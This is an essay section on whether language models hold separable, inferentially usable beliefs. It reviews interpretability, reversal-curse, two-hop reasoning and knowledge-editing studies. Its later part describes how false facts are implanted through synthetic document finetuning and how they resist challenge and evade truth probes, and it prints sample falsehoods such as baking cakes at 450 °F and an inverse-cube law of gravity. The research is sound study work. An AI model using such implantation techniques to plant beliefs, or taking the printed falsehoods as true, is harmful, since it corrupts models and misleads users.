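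In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues tried to find where the model GPT-J represented the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. Chalmers (2025) describes their method in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*. Given "The Eiffel Tower is in", the model continued with "Paris". The researchers corrupted the activations for "The Eiffel Tower", and the model no longer gave that answer. They then restored the original activations at one place after another to see which brought back "Paris". Apart from the last step before the output, certain activations in a middle layer mattered most. By altering that layer, researchers could make the model place the tower in Rome and even generate advice to fly there to see it.

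Later tests gave less support to the idea that this was a separate belief. Chalmers reports that the altered fact worked in only one direction, so the prompt "Rome has a tower called" did not lead to "the Eiffel Tower". The representations also seemed tied to particular words, since "cheese" and "fromage" were handled quite separately. Someone who believed the tower was in Rome would not usually have these gaps.

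The method also doesn't show where the model stores the fact. Restoring activations in a middle layer shows that information about the tower passes through that layer before the model answers, but the weights that supply it could be elsewhere. Altering the layer might override the fact without removing it. To show that a belief is separable in Henry's sense, researchers would have to change it wherever the model uses it, without changing unrelated beliefs.

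### Many features in the same units

Researchers have had more success separating concepts. A single unit in a language model often responds to many different things, so they look for directions, which are patterns of activation across many units. To find them, Adly Templeton and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders, networks that redescribe a model's activations using a much larger set of units, very few of which are active at once. They applied these to a middle layer of the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. According to Chalmers, that layer represents each piece of text with roughly 10,000 numbers. The largest autoencoder had 34 million units, with about 100 active at a time.

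Just under half of these units seemed interpretable, though Claude itself did the interpreting. One unit responded mainly to text and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, and sometimes to other bridges. When researchers amplified the corresponding direction in the model, the model kept talking about the bridge.

Geometry helps explain how so many features can share so few units. A space of 10,000 dimensions has room for only 10,000 directions at right angles to one another, but for vastly more that are almost at right angles. If few features are active at once, they interfere with each other only slightly. Features can therefore share units and still be separable, so the mixture in Network A's units does not rule out separate features.

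However, these features are not themselves beliefs. A feature for the Golden Gate Bridge could be active in the belief that the bridge is red, the hope that it is open, or a question about its length. The feature is also active only while the model is processing something relevant, so any lasting belief must depend on the weights.

Chalmers thinks a network can't have a separate unit for every proposition, because a system may have infinitely many beliefs, like the person who believes that there are eight planets. Egan notes that theories on which beliefs are stored in a sentence-like form have much the same problem, and that they usually treat most beliefs as dispositions instead of giving each a stored sentence. If Egan is right, Ramsey and colleagues drew too sharp a contrast between neural networks and older models.

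A model could avoid the problem by building propositions from concepts as needed. Chalmers describes work by Feng and colleagues (2024), who trained probes, small classifiers that extract information from a model's activations. One probe identified names, another identified countries, and a third determined which name went with which country. If a text put Greg in Italy, the activations for "Greg" and "Italy" shared values in a particular part of the activation space. The same concepts could then be part of many propositions, as Evans's Generality Constraint requires of thought.

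There is also evidence that individual contents can act separately. Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network to play the board game Othello, then changed the activations that stood for a black piece on one square to those for a white piece. The network then made moves that fit the altered board. This is close to what Ramsey and colleagues thought such networks lacked, although the state of a board mid-game is temporary, unlike a long-held belief.

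A state can be separate from others without being a belief. Millière and Buckner report that researchers have found circuits, parts of a network responsible for a particular behaviour, that make verbs agree with their subjects. Such a circuit may be a distinct cause of what the model writes, but it handles the kind of grammatical information found in Stich's examples of states that are not beliefs.

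Chalmers agrees with Egan that a system can have beliefs without being built around them. He proposes that researchers aim for "thought logging", a running list of a system's most important attitudes, such as its goal of winning a chess game and its estimate that a certain move will win. He allows these attitudes to require much less than human beliefs do, so even a thermostat represents the temperature. To make such a log, researchers would need reliable ways to work out what a system represents and whether the system treats it as a fact, a goal or a supposition, but each entry would not need a separate place in the weights.

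### Can we compare what two networks represent?

Networks with very different weights may still arrange their activations in similar ways. Ramsey and colleagues were comparing weights, and so thought that networks with the same information had nothing relevant in common. Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, proposed a way to measure how similar the arrangements of activations are, in answer to Fodor and Lepore's objection that nobody can compare concepts across spaces whose dimensions may differ in meaning.

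Laakso and Cottrell give two networks the same inputs and record the activations of their hidden units. Within each network, they measure the distance between the activations for every pair of inputs, which gives m(m − 1)/2 distances for m inputs. They then correlate the two lists of distances. For example, if the distances for three inputs are 3, 4 and 5 in one network and 6, 8 and 10 in the other, the correlation is 1, even if the networks have different numbers of units.

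They tested the method on networks that sorted 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. Three sets of networks received measurements of the light from each sample, coded in different ways, and a fourth received only the sample's number in a list ordered by colour. Networks with the same coding but different random starting weights had correlations above 0.87. Correlations between networks with different light-based codings were above 0.8, and correlations between those networks and the fourth set were somewhat lower. Some of this agreement probably came from the inputs, since two of the light-based codings were almost perfectly correlated with each other. But the third had a correlation of only about 0.6 with those two, so training seems to have made the networks more alike than their inputs were.

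Neuroscientists use a similar method to compare brains with computer models, because they do not know which unit in a model corresponds to which measurement from a brain. *Representational Similarity Analysis* (Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini, 2008) introduced a version that describes each system by how differently it responds to the two stimuli in each pair. *The topology and geometry of neural representations* (Lin and Kriegeskorte, 2024) extends it to topology, which roughly concerns which responses are neighbours rather than exactly how far apart they are.

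These measures partly answer the objection that similarity presupposes identity. Laakso and Cottrell pair the activations that the same colour sample produces in each network, so they need not assume that any concept in one network has the same content as a concept in the other. But this pairing relies on a shared cause, so Fodor and Lepore could ask again why such causes should not determine content by themselves. The pairing is also harder for beliefs about things that nobody can show to a network. Researchers could give two language models the sentence "hydrogen is a gas", but they could not assume that it has the same content for both, because that is what they are trying to find out.

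A high correlation can also mislead. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues argue that representational similarity analysis has led researchers to wrong conclusions about how systems work. Suppose that in a set of photographs, all the birds appear against the sky and all the fish in water. A network that recognizes the animals and a network that recognizes only the backgrounds could have very similar patterns of distances. Photographs of birds on water would help tell the two networks apart.

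The correlation describes all the inputs together. If two networks arranged hundreds of animals in the same way, except that one put whales with the fish and the other put them with the mammals, their correlation would still be close to 1.

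## Can language models combine learned facts without writing out the steps?

A network could store a fact separately from all others and still be unable to reason with it, just as speakers cannot reason with their stored rules of grammar. To test a language model for this, researchers can invent two facts, train the model on them in separate documents, check that it has learned both, and then ask a question that it can answer only by combining them. If the stored facts are inferentially promiscuous, the model should be able both to repeat them in the wording it learned and to combine them.

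Suppose that Russ is married to Hay, and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. Researchers can ask a model where Russ's spouse was born under three conditions:

- Both facts are in the prompt, the text that the model receives with the question.
- The model learned both facts in training, so they are in its weights, and it can write out its reasoning before answering.
- The facts are in its weights and it must answer immediately.

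In the last condition, the model has to combine the facts within its layers, which researchers call latent reasoning. If a model fails here but succeeds when it writes out the steps, it has evidently learned both facts and can interpret the question, so the failure must come from combining the facts without writing.

### Facts that work in only one direction

Some inferences need only one stored fact. Anyone who learns that Daphne Barrington is the director of "A Journey Through Time" can infer that the director of "A Journey Through Time" is Daphne Barrington. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found in *The Reversal Curse* that language models often could not make this inference. They finetuned GPT-3 (trained it further) on invented facts about celebrities. For 30 of these facts the description always came before the name, and for another 30 the name came first. Each fact appeared in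 30 wordings. The training text also included other facts in both orders, so that the model could learn that such sentences can be reversed.

When the description came first in training, GPT-3 gave the right name for a description 96.7% of the time, but the right description for a name only 0.1% of the time. When the name came first, it gave the right description 50% of the time but never the right name, and it assigned the right name no higher probability than a random one. Yet models can easily make the reverse inference when the sentence is in the prompt.

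The researchers also tested GPT-4 on real celebrities and their parents. It named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time. This is weaker evidence because the researchers did not know what data GPT-4 was trained on, and its developer may have trained it to avoid revealing information about individuals.

Not every sentence should be reversible, because "B is A" does not always follow from "A is B", as *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out. For example, salmon are fish, but not all fish are salmon. Berglund and colleagues avoided this problem by using descriptions meant to fit only one person.

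The reversal curse resembles being able to spell "deny" but not think of a word ending in E-N-Y. Given the name Daphne Barrington, the model can say what she directed, but given only the title, it can't name her. Stich's claim allows for failures to find a premise. But a person stuck on E-N-Y will recognize "deny" as the answer, whereas GPT-3 showed no sign of favouring the right name.

Other training methods reduce the reversal curse, though perhaps without making the facts more flexible. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) trained models to fill in words hidden from different parts of a sentence. One model then answered 86% of the reversed questions about the invented celebrities, and another answered 45%. Accuracy fell to zero when the researchers never hid the names, so that the models never had to supply them.

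Inside the models, the activations for a fact and for its reverse were far apart. The researchers also found no consistent mapping from one to the other, though they tested only simple, linear ones. They concluded that the models seem to store the two directions separately. If a model needs separate training for each new use of a fact, what it has is closer to a set of narrow habits than to an inferentially promiscuous belief.

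### Two facts learned separately

The example of Russ and Hay comes from *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024). The researchers invented 693 sets of facts, each giving a person's spouse and the spouse's birthplace, and finetuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o. For 450 of the sets, the training text included the two-step question and its answer, with and without written steps, so the models could learn to combine the facts. For the other 243, the models learned only the separate facts, and the researchers then asked them the two-step questions.

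| Where the model got the two facts | Written steps? | Result on new two-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| Separate training documents | Yes | Good accuracy |
| Separate training documents | No | No better than chance |
| The same training document | No | Some correct answers |
| The prompt, among facts about ten other couples | No | Some correct answers |
| One from finetuning, one from the original training | No | About 20% correct |

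All four models failed when they had learned the facts separately and had to answer immediately. The researchers could check the probabilities in two of the models, and both gave the right city no higher probability than a city from another question. When models succeeded with facts from the same document, they may not have reasoned in two steps, because a model that reads about Russ, Hay and Showing together can learn to connect Russ directly with Showing.

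The last row of the table is better evidence of latent reasoning. The researchers taught Llama 3 8B facts such as a fictional person's favourite programming language, then asked who created that language, which it could have learned in its original training. It knew over 99% of the new facts and about 65% of the old ones, so it could not be expected to answer much more than 65% of the combined questions. Measured against that limit, it combined the facts in roughly a third of the cases where it could have.

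Balesni and colleagues could not explain why one old fact made such a difference. Perhaps a model can reason from a programming language more easily because it has read about that language in many contexts. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) provide some support for this in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*. They trained small models from scratch on the lives of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. Some of these people also appeared in two-step statements, such as one giving the birthday of someone's friend without naming the friend. With the best mixture of such statements, a model correctly answered 76% of new two-step questions about the people who had appeared in them. For people who had appeared only in single facts, it correctly answered 1% of two-step questions, although it got 82% of the single facts about them right.

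These models had therefore learned to combine facts about some people without gaining a general ability to do so. They are like Hurley's imagined monkey, which could reason about rank but not about fruit. None of them got more than about 2% of three-step questions right.

Putting the facts in the prompt does not always solve the problem either. Allen-Zhu (2026), in *Physics of Language Models*, gave models three people's birth years, then said that three other people were each born in the same year as one of the first three. The models had to give the birth year of someone in the second group, which they could guess correctly a third of the time. Even the best models with 8 billion parameters were right only about half the time, and they lost most of their advantage over guessing when the prompt also contained about a page of other text. The models had not been trained to follow instructions,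 and Allen-Zhu recommends including examples of such reasoning early in training.

These experiments used models far smaller than the best ones of 2026, so they show how a language model can fail, but not how often the best ones still do. Balesni and colleagues found signs that larger models were closing the gap between answers with and without written steps, but their evidence came from questions about real people and things, and models may have read some of the answers. Yang, Kassner and colleagues reduce this risk in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* by excluding questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in the training text. Otherwise, a model asked which country hosted the Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born might answer "the United States" just because it links her with that country.

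### Facts that no document states

Models can also learn things that none of their training documents state. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein et al., 2024) finetuned GPT-3.5 on the distances and directions between well-known cities and places with names such as "City 50337". Each known city was at least 2,000 km from the place it helped to locate. The model could then often identify City 50337 as Paris, name its country and say what people ate there, without writing out any reasoning. In other experiments, models learned how biased a coin was from individual flips, and worked out a mathematical function from examples of its inputs and outputs.

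GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on every task the researchers gave to both, but the ability was unreliable, and GPT-3.5 never learned some of the functions. GPT-3.5 did worse with up to 200 examples in its prompt than after training on thousands. The researchers concluded that the models probably identified the city during training, rather than recalling the distances when asked about it.

If so, this isn't quite the kind of inference Stich had in mind. He was concerned with how existing beliefs produce new ones, but the model may never have stored the individual distances as facts. Training may instead have adjusted its weights until "City 50337" worked much like another name for Paris. Answering the question about food would then take only one step, from the city to its food. Even so, the model could use what it learned from distances to answer questions about a very different subject, as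 promiscuity requires.

Later experiments found similar abilities. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) reports that models finetuned to choose risky options could report that they were risky. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) describes experiments in which later training examples agreed with some sources and contradicted others, and models absorbed more information from the sources that had proved reliable.

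But models also draw conclusions they should not. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested five language models and argue in *Generalization or Hallucination?* that the same mechanism produces both sound and unsound conclusions, because models learn to associate concepts whether or not they are causally related. For example, if everyone from Lyon in the training text happens to play chess, a model that learns someone else is from Lyon may conclude that they play chess too. People also make bad inferences, so these errors do not show that models make no inferences. But they suggest that some of the models' successes come from learned associations rather than combining facts.

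### Why does the second step fail?

The usual explanation begins with a model's layers, which run in order. Each layer processes a given piece of text only once, and information cannot go back to an earlier layer. To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model has to identify John Lennon and then look up his wife, Yoko Ono. If it identifies Lennon only after the layers that could supply his wife's name have run, it can no longer use them.

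Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, looked for these two steps in six models. They copied activations into an unrelated prompt that led the model to describe what those activations represented. When one 40-layer model answered correctly, the intermediate answer (here, Lennon) could first be read at about layer 8 on average, and the final answer at about layer 17. In four of the six models, the intermediate answer appeared later when the model got the question wrong, as the explanation predicts.

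The researchers then took questions that a model got wrong although it had learned both facts. They copied activations from a later layer into an earlier one and continued the computation from there, so that the earlier layers could process the information again. This corrected 32% to 66% of the errors, depending on the model and which word's activations they copied. They counted an error as corrected if any choice of layers worked, so the method is not a practical way to fix errors. But it shows that the models often had the information they needed and could use it when some of their layers were run again.

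The order of the layers in which a model stores facts can't fully explain its failures. Balesni and colleagues point out that if facts were spread evenly across the layers, about half of all pairs would be in the right order by chance, so models should answer about half of the questions correctly. They also trained Llama 3 8B to store the first facts in its early layers and the second facts in later ones, and it still did little better than chance. They suggest that a model learns one representation of Hay as an answer and another as the start of a new look-up. If the two don't match, identifying Hay won't help the model find her birthplace.

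Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, found evidence for a similar explanation in a small model trained on 40,000 invented facts. The model learned to answer new two-step questions if the second fact had also been the second step of other questions in training, but failed if it had only seen that fact alone. When it learned a fact alone, its lower layers found the answer and its upper layers only had to turn that answer into a word, so the upper layers never learned to look up the fact.

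Two changes to the model support this account. The researchers trained the upper layers further on the facts the model had seen only alone, using activations instead of words, and the model then did much better on the questions it had failed. They also trained a model that goes through the same four layers twice, so it can use the same stored facts for both steps. This model answered 97% of the questions when the second fact was the only one it had seen alone, and 84% when it had seen both alone. When the facts were about the real world and written in ordinary language, such models answered between 62% and 79% of these questions.

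*Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026) reports that repeating layers also allows longer chains of reasoning, though too many repetitions limit performance on the hardest questions. *DiscoLoop* (2026) found that in a similar model, only 9% of the two-step answers from training were available after the first pass, but all of them were available after the second. The model was therefore combining facts on the second pass instead of recalling memorized answers, though it was still far from perfect on new questions.

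Models may not always work through the steps in order. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, examined four-step questions that Llama 3 8B answered correctly. On average, the final answer could be read at about layer 4, before the first intermediate answer at about layer 6. They suggest that the model recalls several likely answers early and selects among them later. They did not find this reversed order in two-step questions, so the result does not contradict the explanation of why models fail on those.

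### Does written reasoning count?

Writing out the steps solves the problem of layer order. Once a model has written "Hay", that word goes back through all its layers as part of the text, and the model can look up Hay's birthplace as easily as if asked directly. Models that reason in text now prove major theorems, which requires combining many facts in new ways. The limits of latent reasoning are therefore little evidence about whether a model has promiscuity if promiscuity belongs to the whole system, including the text it writes, though they may matter a great deal if it has to belong to the stored facts themselves.

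There is some reason to exclude the text the model writes. Block's blindsight patient could reason only from his belief in his own guess, not from the visual information behind it. Similarly, one could say that the model reasons from the sentence "Russ is married to Hay", and that the fact in its weights only produces that sentence.

But people's ordinary beliefs often work in much the same way. Ani usually has to think of her belief that salmon are fish before she can draw a conclusion from it, and the thought has the same content as the belief. The model's sentence likewise has the same content as the stored fact. The model can also state the fact whenever someone asks who Russ is married to, whereas the patient was only guessing. If the sentence is like a thought coming to mind, then the stored fact is much more like a belief than a stored rule of grammar.

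People also use writing to hold the results of earlier steps. Someone who can multiply 47 by 86 only on paper still believes that six times seven is 42, and uses that belief in the calculation. They need to write because their memory is limited, and we don't conclude from this that their beliefs about numbers can't be combined. A model's text can play the same role.

The comparison is less convincing for very short inferences, since it would be odd if someone who knew both facts had to write down the name of Russ's wife before saying where she was born. But a person has time to think of Hay first, perhaps in silent speech, while the model has to begin its answer after a single pass through its layers. A person who had to answer in a fraction of a second might also fail. Requiring an immediate answer from the model may therefore be stricter than anything Stich asked of people.

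A model may also have something like silent thought. Anthropic's paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* concerns activations that a model is ready to put into words. According to Bownds's summary in *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026), the paper argues that a small set of activations is available for report, reasoning and flexible use, while most of the model's processing is automatic. If so, a stored fact might become widely available before the model writes anything. But these activations are temporary, so the fact would have to reach them from the weights.

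Writing out the steps helps less with the reversal curse. The model has to retrieve the fact that Daphne Barrington directed "A Journey Through Time" before it can reason from it, and the title doesn't prompt it to recall her name. It could list every director it knows and check what each one directed, but that would work only if her name came up. So a model can fail to use a fact it knows because it can't retrieve it, no matter how many steps it writes out.

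Two-step questions also test something narrower than Stich's claim. Russ's marriage and Hay's birthplace are both facts about Hay, whereas Stich's conditionals could link a rule of grammar to a mistake by Chomsky. Researchers could test the claim more directly by teaching a model in one document that Russ is married to Hay, and in another that if Russ is married to Hay then a certain bridge is closed. They could ask whether the bridge is closed, with and without written reasoning. If the model answered correctly only with written reasoning, they could add the conditional to the prompt and ask again for an immediate answer. A correct one would suggest that the model can combine the stored fact with a conditional, and that its difficulty had been in retrieving both at once.

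## Do facts implanted in a language model reach its other reasoning?

In knowledge editing, researchers change a particular fact that a trained language model relies on, then check what else the model says and does differently. If the new fact works like an inferentially promiscuous belief, the model should be able to use it in reasoning about many other subjects. If the content of a belief depends on the beliefs around it, changing one sentence may not be enough to give the model the new belief. Mrs. T, for example, could still say that McKinley was assassinated when she no longer knew what dying was.

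To judge an edit, researchers need to know which of the model's other answers should change. Sometimes this is obvious, as when Ani learns that whales are mammals and so should stop counting them as fish, but often it is much less clear.

### What should change along with an edited fact?

Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, argue that editing a model raises an old philosophical problem about how a rational person should revise beliefs. Suppose a model learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are from the same country. This doesn't settle which country it is, since both might be American, Canadian, or from somewhere else. Stranger edits have consequences that nobody could list. For example, if the moon is made of cheese, the Apollo astronauts may have brought back cheese and told the public it was rock.

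Other consequences are only probable. If a model learns that a newly discovered animal has a backbone, it should change its estimate of how likely the animal is to be venomous, but even experts may disagree about how much. The right change also depends on background beliefs. Suppose every raven seen so far is black, and the next object examined is a green apple. This proves that all ravens are black if the apple was the last unexamined object in the world, but it is almost no evidence if billions remain. So when an edited model gives a surprising answer, it may have failed to revise its beliefs, or it may have revised them sensibly given background beliefs that the researchers don't know about. This difficulty comes from holism about evidence and arises whether or not holism about content is true.

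Hase and colleagues also question whether the usual editing methods are a fair test. A person who hears that the Space Needle is in London can ask who said so and why, whereas an editing method typically just adjusts the model's weights until it completes "The Space Needle is in" with "London". Models learn from a fixed body of text, so their training never requires them to revise what they have learned, and there is little reason to expect a few adjustments to produce rational revision. If an edit does not spread to related facts, the cause may be the editing method rather than the way the model stores those facts.

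Hase and colleagues then trained a model with 83 million parameters on sentences about a partly invented world, where some facts make others likely. For example, where people studied affects what they probably do for a living. This let the researchers use the rules of probability to calculate what the model should believe after each edit. One edit changed where a woman called Grace Stone Coates had studied, which should have changed her most likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician. The model learned the new place of study but did not change her occupation to match. Across all the edits that should have changed a second answer, the model got the edited fact right every time but the second answer right only 1% of the time.

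Those edited facts were almost completely isolated, but the model was tiny. It had memorized more than 90% of the facts in its training text, yet even before the edits it did not seem to have learned what "and", "or" and "not" mean. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that a larger model might do better.

### Early tests of whether edits spread

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) tested larger models on facts that follow more directly from an edit. If an edit gives the singer Prince a new brother, then Prince is also that man's brother, and the founder of Prince's record label has a new brother, but Prince's mother should stay the same. The researchers counted only edits that had worked, and only questions whose underlying facts the model had known beforehand.

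Methods that changed the weights, including the one that had implanted the claim that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, averaged between 38% and 66% correct on these questions. Starting the prompt with "Imagine that" and the new fact, without changing the weights, worked better. On a Llama model with 7 billion parameters, its accuracy was 29 percentage points higher than that of the Eiffel Tower method.

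Cohen and colleagues examined 200 of the Llama model's failures after weight edits. The model had given its old answer in only about a fifth of them. In the rest, it gave another wrong answer or something like "unknown". The edits had therefore affected related facts, but often by disrupting them. Such disruption shows that the edited fact and the related fact are connected in the weights, but it is not an inference from one to the other.

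Some of these failures probably occur because the models have difficulty combining two facts without writing out the steps, even when the facts are unedited. *MQuAKE* (2023) reports that GPT-J answered direct questions about edited facts almost perfectly after most kinds of edit, but did much worse on questions that combined an edited fact with others. It improved substantially when it wrote out the steps. The edits also contributed to the failures, since GPT-J had done better on such questions before the edits.

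### Implanting a fact with its surroundings

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, asked whether any method can make a model treat a false fact the way it treats what it learned in its original training. They chose 24 facts at four levels of plausibility, two of which depend on the model's knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training text ends.

| Grade | Number of facts | Example of an implanted falsehood |
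|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Cakes should bake at 450 °F (the usual temperature is 350 °F) |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs its own cracks by absorbing methane from the air |
| Event before the cutoff | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion protections from the state constitution in 2022 (they voted to keep them) |
| Event after the cutoff | 5 | An uprising against the Syrian president Bashar al-Assad failed in December 2024 (it succeeded) |

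For each fact, the researchers used a several-paragraph description of a world in which it is true, with background, supporting reasons and possible consequences. This deals with part of the problem that Hase and colleagues raised, because the description can specify what else is different in that world. For example, if gravity followed a different law, the description could specify whether a year on Earth would still be the same length.

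Slocum and colleagues then compared three ways of implanting the facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B, a model with 70 billion parameters:

- **Prompting.** Claude wrote 20 persuasive sets of instructions for each fact, and the researchers put the most effective one before the conversation.
- **Direct weight edits.** The researchers broke the description into single sentences and used a recent method called AlphaEdit to change the weights to fit them.
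- **Synthetic document finetuning.** Claude wrote 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, as if the description were true. The researchers trained Llama further on these documents, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

### Did the models use the facts elsewhere?

The tests of generality come closest to testing promiscuity. For the cake fact, one practical task was to write code for a smart oven. A question on causal implications was about safety rules in commercial bakeries and didn't mention the baking temperature. The model also had to roughly estimate a bakery's budget for maintaining equipment, which depends on oven temperature because heat affects how long ovens last. Claude judged whether each answer fitted the false fact or the true one. The results leave out answers that fitted both.

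Prompting and training on synthetic documents both led Llama to use the implanted facts in all three kinds of test, though less reliably for egregious facts in practical tasks. Editing the model's weights directly worked poorly. One implanted fact was that traders unconsciously favour prices related to the Fibonacci sequence. A user asked whether a master's course in finance should require more psychology and neuroscience. The model trained on documents recommended both subjects and cited the invented brain scans from its training. The prompted model gave much the same answer. The model with edited weights gave arguments for each side and never mentioned the traders' supposed preference.

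Although all the training documents were in English, the model was just as likely to give the implanted answer in Spanish, Russian, Arabic or Korean as in English. What it learned was therefore not tied to particular English words, whereas some earlier weight edits seemed to be.

### Did the models believe the facts or only suppose them?

A claim can be used widely in reasoning whether it is believed or only supposed, as Sanjay's reasoning about whales showed. A prompted model might therefore only be supposing the implanted fact. The robustness tests help to distinguish belief from supposition.

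In one test, the researchers told each model that its recent training had included something false, and asked it to answer from common sense. The prompted model said the Kansas amendment had failed, but the model trained on documents still said it had passed. In other tests, the models had to find the errors in a text that agreed with the implanted fact, or defend the fact over four rounds of argument with Claude. Prompted models often gave up the implanted facts, while document-trained models mostly kept them, except for some of the egregious facts.

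Letting the model reason before answering made little difference. The researchers implanted six of the facts in Qwen3-32B, a model that writes out its reasoning, and had it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens (words or parts of words). It switched between the implanted claim and the true one partway through in at most 10% of cases. When asked about cakes, it noted that 350 °F was common advice but settled on 450 °F.

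A further experiment directly compared implanted facts with suppositions. The researchers told an ordinary model to pretend that a false fact was true, then asked it questions where a wrong answer could cause real harm. It dropped the pretence much more often than the document-trained model dropped its implanted fact, at least for subtle facts and events before the cutoff. People likewise tend to stop acting on a supposition when something important depends on the truth.

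Still, if Helton is right that believers must be able to revise their beliefs, a state that survived every challenge would look less like a belief. But the model gave the implanted answer far less often when it appeared to find a detailed account of the truth through a web search. A false account found the same way, however, also swayed a model with no implanted facts, even though that model already knew the truth. The models may therefore have been deferring to whatever the search returned, without weighing it against what they knew.

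The models' learning also looks unlike ordinary learning from testimony. The researchers began every document with a notice that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. The notice weakened the egregious facts but had little or no effect on the others, although a model could easily spot it when asked whether the documents were trustworthy. People who read such a notice on every article would have good reason not to believe the articles. Training here seems to have produced the new state without any inference about whether the source was reliable.

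### Did the facts look true inside the model?

Slocum and colleagues also trained a probe on the models' activations to tell true from false, using 200 simple statements of general knowledge, and then applied it to statements about the implanted facts. After either prompting or document training, the probe usually classified the implanted falsehood as true and the real fact as false. The exceptions were again the most egregious falsehoods.

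This probe might have missed other signs that the implanted facts were false, so the researchers designed a stricter test. They implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 facts that it had learned in the ordinary way. They then trained probes to separate the falsehoods from the other 40 facts, each time leaving out one of the 60 and testing the probe on it. If a probe could recognize a falsehood it had not trained on, the implanted falsehoods must have had something in common.

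The probes detected most of the false facts that came from documents. They missed all of the events after the cutoff and three of the five before it. Probes like these, which can only add up weighted activations, could not distinguish the most plausible falsehoods from things the model had learned normally.

But the difference the probes detected may not be disbelief. The synthetic documents used words expressing surprise much more often than ordinary web pages do, and the probes seem to have relied partly on how normal or unexpected a statement was. Someone who remembers being astonished by a fact may believe it as firmly as any other. The implanted true facts came from the same kind of documents, which should have made it harder for the probes to rely on such clues. When the researchers left these facts out, the probes caught more of the falsehoods about events before the cutoff.

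### Did the model infer the consequences or learn them?

The training documents describe some of the fact's consequences, which weakens the tests of generality as evidence of inference. If several documents discuss burns in bakeries that use very hot ovens, the model could answer the question about safety rules by recalling what it read. The model might then have a collection of separately learned habits, as models seem to have when they need training on a fact in both directions.

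One of the researchers' experiments can be interpreted either way. They kept the number of documents at 40,000 but varied how many different instructions Claude had used to write them. At one extreme, every document was a paraphrase of the original description. More varied documents made little difference to the model's performance on direct questions about the fact, but greatly improved it on less direct ones. Slocum and colleagues conclude that variety forces the model to integrate the fact with its existing knowledge. But the improvement may just be because varied documents mention more of the fact's consequences.

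Some of the spread may not be inference. After simple document training, models tended to bring up the implanted subject even where it was barely relevant, which inferential promiscuity does not require. For example, a model trained on a false story about the approval of a drug called Relyvrio might mention the drug in advice about choosing a career in health policy. Mixing in ordinary web pages reduced this tendency, as did starting each synthetic document with a marker that the model was not trained to produce, but some of it remained.

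Other results are harder to explain as recall. The model trained on a false law of gravity gave different estimates of how likely astronomers were to find planets around other stars. Unless the documents discussed such searches, the model had to infer at least part of the answer. To rule out recall, researchers could remove every mention of one kind of consequence, such as the wear on ovens, from the documents. They could also give the model an arbitrary conditional, as with Russ and Hay, such as that if cakes bake at 450 °F, then a certain theatre will close. So far they have tested only consequences related to the fact's subject.

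These experiments also don't test whether a single belief can change by itself. The documents implant a whole story, and the researchers also gave AlphaEdit every part of that story, so a lack of surrounding facts can't explain its poor results. Researchers could test this by training one model on documents that give only the new baking temperature and another on the full story. If the first model could repeat the temperature and combine it with the conditional about the theatre, but could not say anything sensible about hot ovens, its state would resemble Mrs. T's. Like her case, that result would support molecularism but not holism.

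### The inverse-cube law

Under Newton's law of gravity, doubling the distance between two objects reduces the force between them to a quarter. One of the egregious facts was that the force falls to an eighth, because it varies with the inverse cube of the distance. A model trained on this false law used it to solve physics problems. But when the researchers showed the model a text that stated the law and asked what was wrong, it could say that the law was false.

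The language model resembles Ben, who told everyone that the bridge was closed and then set off to drive across it. It may have two conflicting beliefs stored separately, as the fragmentation model would suggest, and use one for physics problems and the other when asked for criticism. Or it may have learned to use the inverse-cube law in exercises without believing it, as a student might learn the rules of an imaginary world.

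How the models behave after the criticism helps somewhat in choosing between these explanations. When models were asked to identify the errors in a text and then answer the original question again, they gave the implanted answer much less often the second time if the fact was egregious. David Lewis likewise gave up one of his beliefs about Princeton once he considered them all together. But a conversation does not change a model's weights, so a model that has rejected the law in one conversation may well use it again in the next. This fits the view that the model has two conflicting beliefs better than the view that it has changed a single belief. It also fits the view that the model is going along with an exercise, which it stops when someone asks for the truth.

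Implausible facts were harder to implant in most of the tests. On most measures, the probability that a model gave to a false fact before training accounted for nearly 60% of the variation in how deeply facts were implanted. A false law of gravity may be hard to implant because the inverse-square law is connected to much else that the model has learned about orbits, tides and falling objects, all of which counts against the false law. This would again be holism about evidence, not about content. Alternatively, the model may have learned the correct law too thoroughly to replace, because that law appears very often in ordinary text.

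### Facts supplied in the prompt

Synthetic document finetuning needs new training for each fact. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to train a single model to believe any fact placed in a marked part of its prompt. They finetuned Qwen3-8B on documents about many invented facts, with each document preceded by the fact it assumed, then tested the model on new facts. They counted an answer as belief only if the model acted on the fact and never mentioned, even in its written reasoning, that the fact came from the prompt.

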